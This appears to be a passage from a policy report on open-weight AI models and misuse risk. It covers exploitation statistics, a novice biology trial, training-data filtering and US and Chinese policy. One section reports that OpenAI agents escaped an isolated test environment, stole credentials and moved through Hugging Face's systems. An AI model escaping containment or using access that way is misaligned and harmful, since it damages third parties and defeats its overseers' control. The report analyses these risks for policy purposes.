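Most of that rise came after June. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or 2.7 a day. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, although recorded flaws had risen by 45%. The other 868 came in the next 136 days, or 6.4 a day. If the counts are comparable, the number of flaws newly exploited each day more than doubled once the number of recorded flaws rose sharply, as would be expected if attackers exploited a constant share of recorded flaws.

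These figures may not be fully comparable. Garrity counted flaws by the date of the first evidence of exploitation, so VulnCheck could have learned later about some that attackers had exploited before July. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several lists, listed only 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026. That would put about half of VulnCheck's total in the last ten weeks or so, which could mean that attacks suddenly increased or that many older cases were added at once.

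The percentage is also a rough measure. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so many of the flaws on the 2026 list date from earlier years. Attackers have also had little time to use the newest ones. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the number of records without making software less safe. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that GitHub and VulnCheck had entered many old flaws into the records.

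Attackers did get faster. In Garrity's figures, the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed about the same.

### What defenders gain from finding more flaws

Software companies find and fix many of the new flaws themselves. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July 2026, 401 of which its own staff had found, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier (Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026)). As of late July, the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no increase for the year.

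Flaws found with AI don't seem to be unusually attractive to attackers either. Of 1,061 that Garrity could trace to AI-assisted searches, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a true rate of 2%. The sample also contains only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI will usually keep it secret.

So AI has helped defenders fix a very large number of flaws, and attackers have probably become more active too. None of these figures separates open models from closed ones. The rise in exploitation came around the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but closed models were also improving quickly, and attackers who found flaws just by reading the new CVEs had twice as many to choose from.

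### The novice biology trial

Much of the information relevant to biological weapons was public before language models existed. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding it. Those studies tested people only on written tasks, not on practical work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. They randomly split 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, including videos, but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks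 that together represent the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

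The trial was less informative than the researchers had hoped because so few people in either group finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The result is consistent with a small decrease in success, no effect or a substantial increase, but it is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virologists in two months.

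The study is weaker evidence about later models. Some of the participants' problems came from the models' mistakes, such as wrong DNA sequences and unsuitable materials, and newer models may make fewer of them. Other problems came from the participants, who may not have known what to ask or noticed when an answer was wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Better written answers might not help much with those skills, but better ways of showing people what to do could.

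The trial also included no open models. Its results would have applied to them roughly once they matched the closed models that participants used. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the trial, on Epoch's general index in April 2026, and open models have improved since. The trial can't put an upper limit on what a novice, let alone a trained biologist, could do with the best open model of December 2026.

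Defenders also gain less in biology than in software. A software company can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw and send out a fix within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes far longer. A low probability of a successful attack is therefore less comforting in biology, where one success could do enormous damage.

### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Defenders also gain when they can run a capable model without anyone's permission. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the agents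 had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

The staff first tried leading closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. In hours rather than the usual days, they used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

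A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own agents, which had escaped from an isolated environment for security tests. OpenAI (2026) has asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to independently assess how the models behaved.

Hugging Face described using GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, although the title of CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* suggests the model helped stop it. Hugging Face's staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. GLM-5.2's advantage over closed models also depended on the rules set by those models' providers. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. If Hugging Face had already been a member, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, though it would still have had to send the log to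 another company.

People disagree about how far the case generalises. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said this was overstated because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face has expert staff and enough hardware to run GLM-5.2, but most hospitals have neither, so they will benefit mainly if software and security companies do this work for them.

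### Why misuse of open models is hard to observe

Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but could not tell which model was behind it, and wrote in its first report that the attacker might have used either a closed or an open model. The public found out because OpenAI, which ran the model, disclosed what had happened. If a criminal had run an open model on a private server, there would have been no such company to identify it.

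Companies with closed models regularly find misuse by monitoring how people use them. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could detect this partly because it operates the system that Claude runs on. Moonshot can't see what people do with Kimi when they run it on their own hardware.

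Public reports can overstate the danger of closed models relative to open ones if misuse of closed models is easier to trace. Suppose people misuse closed models 100 times and open models 500 times, and investigators trace half of the closed cases but only 2% of the open ones. The public would read about 50 cases involving closed models and 10 involving open ones, although open models were misused five times as often.

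The difficulty of tracing misuse to open models also limits what we can learn from an absence of reports. If investigators trace 1% of serious cases to an open model, there is a 90% chance of no reports in a year with ten cases and a 37% chance in a year with 100. A year without reports is only about two and a half times as likely with ten cases as with 100, so it is weak evidence that misuse is rare. If investigators traced half of all cases, even ten cases would almost certainly produce a report, and a year without one would be strong evidence that misuse was rare.

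The image variants are the best-documented harm partly because people shared them on a public website. Exploiting a flaw leaves traces on the victim's computer, but they rarely show which model, if any, helped the attacker. Someone who asks an open model for help with a pathogen and then gives up leaves no public trace.

People who rent computing power are easier to observe. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies offering ready-to-use open models know which models their customers are running, so developers could arrange some monitoring with them. This could cover many users of the largest models, but it would miss anyone with enough hardware to run the models themselves and most users of small models, including the image generators behind the clearest harm so far.

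## How can the time before capabilities spread be used or lengthened?

A lag of four to seven months in hacking ability gives software companies time to fix many flaws, but hospitals and power companies may not have installed the fixes by then. Biological defences take far longer. Developers can lengthen the lag by leaving dangerous material out of training data, delaying a model's release or making closed models harder to copy. How much this helps depends largely on what other companies publish.

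### Helen Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed treating the time before capabilities spread as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that a single attack could be catastrophic, but thinks trying to prevent access indefinitely would be invasive and wouldn't work.

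Training the best model gets more expensive, so a rule about the frontier needs to cover only a few companies with enormous data centres. But reproducing a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known virus, gets cheaper, so a rule about that ability has to cover a growing number of people. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

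Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation among the burdens of nuclear controls, and attributes what success there was to the need for enriched uranium. Advanced chips may similarly limit who can train frontier models, but a person can run a small downloaded model on a gaming PC.

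Toner would use the time before capabilities spread to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare for AI-driven attacks, to build the best models' abilities into widely used security software, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and to stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as a non-expert's examples. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work of this kind alongside limits on the models.

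People can also gain time by recognising sooner that a capability is coming. Toner thought one buffer had already begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Such a warning lets people start preparing earlier, though it doesn't delay any release.

The strategy could still fail. Toner worries that several new threats might arrive at once, or that a new technique might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3's gains from post-training alone make the second worry look more serious. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

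### Wider access and stronger leaders

Dangerous capabilities would spread eventually even if nobody published weights. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express the performance $p$ that a developer gets by spending $i$ dollars on training as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Better chips provide more computing for the same money, and better training methods get more performance from the same computing. Together, these improvements lower the cost of reaching any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The improvements also let each developer reach higher performance on the same budget, which is the performance effect. As a result, more people reach old capabilities while the biggest spenders discover new ones.

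Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier whose training cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. If a hacking ability cost $100 million to develop and its cost fell at that rate, a company with $10 million could afford it after about 21 months, and a university group with $100,000 after a little over five years. By then, the first developer could spend $100 million to train a model that would originally have cost $100 billion.

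Publishing a model's weights removes most of the wait for people with small budgets. If the company with $10 million releases its model, the university group gets the ability after 21 months, and so do people who could never have trained a model.

Because leading developers stay ahead, they can use stronger models to find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. This advantage shrinks if a capability approaches a ceiling, since followers can then catch up, although a rich company could still run many more copies of its model. Pilz and colleagues doubt the advantage would be enough in biology, where even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one.

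### Six months to patch software

To protect a computer from a newly discovered flaw, defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it, write and test a fix, and get the owner to install it. Suppose they take 30 days to find it after getting access to a closed model, and another 60 to produce the fix. From day 90, half of the remaining computers install the fix every $h$ days. If an open-weight model can exploit the flaw after $L$ days, the share of computers still exposed on that day is

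$$2^{-(L-90)/h}$$

These times are hypothetical, but they give a sense of what a longer lag would be worth:

| Days until an open model can exploit the flaw | Still exposed if half update every 30 days | Still exposed if half update every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 79% |
| 180 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 194 | 9% | 45% |
| 360 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

A six-month lag before a capability spreads is fairly comfortable for organisations that update quickly, but it leaves half of the slower ones exposed. Two more weeks would help the slower organisations only a little, while another six months would help them a great deal. Some equipment never gets updates, so no realistic lag would protect it.

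AI has also made finding flaws much faster than dealing with them. Z.ai and Chinese security teams identified 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to news.baeke.info (2026). The flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. Disclosing the rest within six months would require about 92 disclosures a week. Maintainers may already have fixed some of the secret flaws, since embargoes are usually meant to give them time. But Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after the launch, and anyone who downloaded them could then use the model to search the same projects.

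Security fixes can also help attackers. GLM-5.3, for example, built exploits from Firefox's fixes. Once open models can do this, defenders have to install every later fix within days. They would therefore gain more by using the time before then to speed up their updates permanently than by using it to clear one backlog of old flaws.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding flaws and distributing fixes, working with AI companies and with organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Organisations like these hospitals and banks are the most likely to be in the table's right-hand column.

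### Biological defences take years

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that defending against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case, while a capable model might help someone make one quickly from widely available materials. The claim about what a model might do is a prediction, which the novice trial of mid-2025 models neither confirmed nor ruled out.

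If a defence takes three years to build and open models lag closed ones by six months, people have to start building it 30 months before the first closed model has the dangerous ability. Doubling the lag to a year would reduce that only to 24 months. For slow defences, an early forecast helps much more than a short delay in publishing weights.

Governments can also begin preparing without knowing which virus an attacker would choose. Toner suggests vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, factories that can scale up quickly, and better disease monitoring. Masks and DNA screening could probably be in place much sooner than a new vaccine.

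### When one company holds back

A capability becomes public as soon as any one company publishes it. Suppose the first company is ready to release at time $t_1$ and the next at $t_2$. If the first company waits for an extra period $d$, the public gets the capability later by

$$\min(d,\ t_2 - t_1)$$

If a rival is six weeks behind, delaying a release by two weeks gains the full two weeks, but delaying it by a year gains only six weeks. A company that isn't in the lead gains no time by holding back unless the leaders do too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

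The best open-weight models are Chinese, so it is hard for the United States to delay the spread of capabilities by restricting its own companies. Even a complete halt to American releases would not change when the public gets those models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

People with a model's weights can train away safeguards that its developer added after pre-training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that independent testers have confirmed resistance to at most a few hundred steps of further training.

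O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning the dangerous material by filtering it out of their training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Software searched every document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a small language model and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

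Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target topics without making them worse at unrelated tasks. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by the post-training methods that O'Brien and colleagues compared.

That is a big improvement in resistance, but *Open Technical Problems* estimates that an attack of thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers may find it harder to collect the right text and tell whether the result is correct, though researchers don't yet know how much that would hold them back. The models were also small and not very knowledgeable to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%.

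An attacker can also give a filtered model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use the relevant text when it was in the prompt. A post-training method helped against this, but none of the defenses they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with letting the model look things up. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical sources, so a model that knows no virology might still be less useful than one that does, even when both can consult the same sources. According to *Open Technical Problems*, nobody has directly tested this in large models.

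Filtering training data seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well when they target a narrow topic or a general behaviour such as refusing requests. The results also depend on how the filtering is done, since one version that OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective.

This approach is better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can remove most text about dangerous viruses and still have an excellent programming model, but a model has to understand security flaws to avoid writing them into code. A model can also learn to hack by trial and error, because exploits are quick to check, unlike most work with viruses. When Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the model's score on the company's hacking test fell by less than ten points.

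Even in biology, filtering by one company delays a capability only until another publishes an equally good unfiltered model. It also can't remove anything from models that are already public. But filtering costs companies little and lets them keep releasing models openly, so persuading many of them to filter may be easier than persuading them to stop publishing.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it promised to hold back the weights for two weeks while it finished safety evaluations and security hardening (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time.

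Z.ai then published the weights. By 6 September, Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, though that probably includes many repeat and automated downloads. The model card there lists the model's hacking scores but doesn't include results from the safety evaluation or describe the hardening, so readers can't tell what changed in the two weeks.

The two-week delay kept the capability from the public for that time. Kimi K3, which was already available, was much worse at writing exploits, so attackers probably had no equally good open alternative. But two weeks is short compared with the time it takes to fix software and install the fixes. In the table, the delay reduces the exposed share for slow organisations from 50% to 45%.

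A staged release also gives a company a last chance to change its plans. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way, because users can download that model's weights and keep them. To keep the option of withdrawing a model, a developer might publish most of it and hold the rest on its own servers for a while. But this makes the model slower to use, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

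### Withheld models and distillation

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back for much longer than two weeks. On 2 June 2026 it said 150 more organisations in 15 countries would get access so they could strengthen their systems (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). Those organisations had at most 73 days before Z.ai announced a model that could write exploits about as well, and at most 87 days before Z.ai's planned release of the weights. The first fixes in the patching example would be ready to install at roughly that point.

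Withholding a model gives a head start to the defenders who get access, but other developers keep working on their own models. It does little for companies without access. By choosing its partners, Anthropic decided which defenders could use the four to five months before an open model caught up at writing exploits.

Restricting access may also slow the followers, because they can't train on a model's answers if they can't send it questions. In the earlier illustration, distillation cut a one-year lag to about six months. If that were right, stopping distillation completely would restore the one-year lag and reduce the exposed share for slow organisations in the table from 50% to 12.5%. This is a best case, because nobody knows how much distillation has contributed to the catch-up, and companies that have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts are unlikely to give up easily.

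One closed company can't limit distillation alone, because a follower that loses access to Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini. It could also distill a strong open-weight model, whose developer can't block anyone. Limits would work better if the leading companies shared information about suspicious accounts, but American antitrust law makes them cautious about cooperating.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

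On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open models. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They acknowledge that nobody can take back published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", leave ordinary distillation alone, and use targeted legal measures against unlawful copying.

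This position assumes that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in supports that assumption. The case is weaker for organisations that take months to install updates. The letter discusses cyberattacks but not biological weapons, where the assumption is hardest to defend.

Amodei replied within days. He agreed with much of the letter and denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open weights. He wrote that banning their use by American businesses would protect Anthropic from competition, but criminals would ignore the ban. He wants tighter controls on chips sold to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

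Amodei's proposals rest on the beliefs that Chinese companies can't keep up without American chips and models, and that biological defences will be too slow. Mandatory tests also depend on testers being able to recognise a dangerous model before release, which is difficult when further training can double its scores. Özcan and colleagues make a similar assumption when they propose that companies open a model only with credible evidence that they can control its risks. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, so China would need to take part.

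### Monitoring first, and the White House framework

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It proposed that the government collect evidence of risks and prepare to act if they grew. This approach makes sense if warning signs appear early enough. Hacking tests have provided such signs, since closed models usually show a new ability months before open ones. Evidence of actual harm is less dependable, because investigators can rarely tell which open model an attacker used. If a government waits for that evidence, the weights may already have spread widely.

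The Trump administration has also left open models alone so far. Its June order asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework officials showed companies on 4 August is voluntary, covers only closed models, and explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Officials told companies at the time that they were considering extending it to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The government had still not published the framework by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

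Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a formal regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours (quoted in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). The framework is based on the belief that AI moves too fast for binding rules. It will give useful warning only if closed models continue to show dangerous abilities first, as they mostly have so far. But a warning doesn't slow down an open developer. Delaying a closed release by 30 days would hold up companies that learn from the model's outputs, but not those that develop the same ability themselves.

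Chinese companies have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the scheme was never going to be the right tool for models like Kimi K3. The administration has considered other measures, including cutting off American access to some Chinese models and making companies that host them liable for security breaches. These might protect American users from faults in the models, but they would not stop an attacker who already had the weights.

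Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models in the US would give other countries the lead in them. That would happen only if foreign companies kept publishing their models, as they were still doing at the end of 2026.

### A proposed trade, and China's choice

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, wants more American open models. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security and against distillation without breaking antitrust law. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging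 Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%.

The proposal requires a model that is good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish. The institute thinks such models exist, but only in a narrow range. A new release adds little risk if it is no better at hacking or biology than models people can already download. To attract users, it would have to be better at something else, but general programming ability is hard to separate from hacking ability. With a fixed schedule, defenders would at least know when to expect the next release, and cooperation against distillation might also lengthen the lag before capabilities spread.

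Chinese policy matters more for how long the interval lasts, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. The day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China reports that he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech, and it suggests that limits may now be necessary. Open release has so far suited both the Chinese government and its AI industry. Support could weaken if Chinese leaders came to believe that attackers would also use these models against China.

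Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible for this reason. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's filtering were voluntary, and a rival could have undermined either one by not doing the same. If the Chinese government required every company to take similar steps, the rule would affect most of the strongest open-weight models at once.
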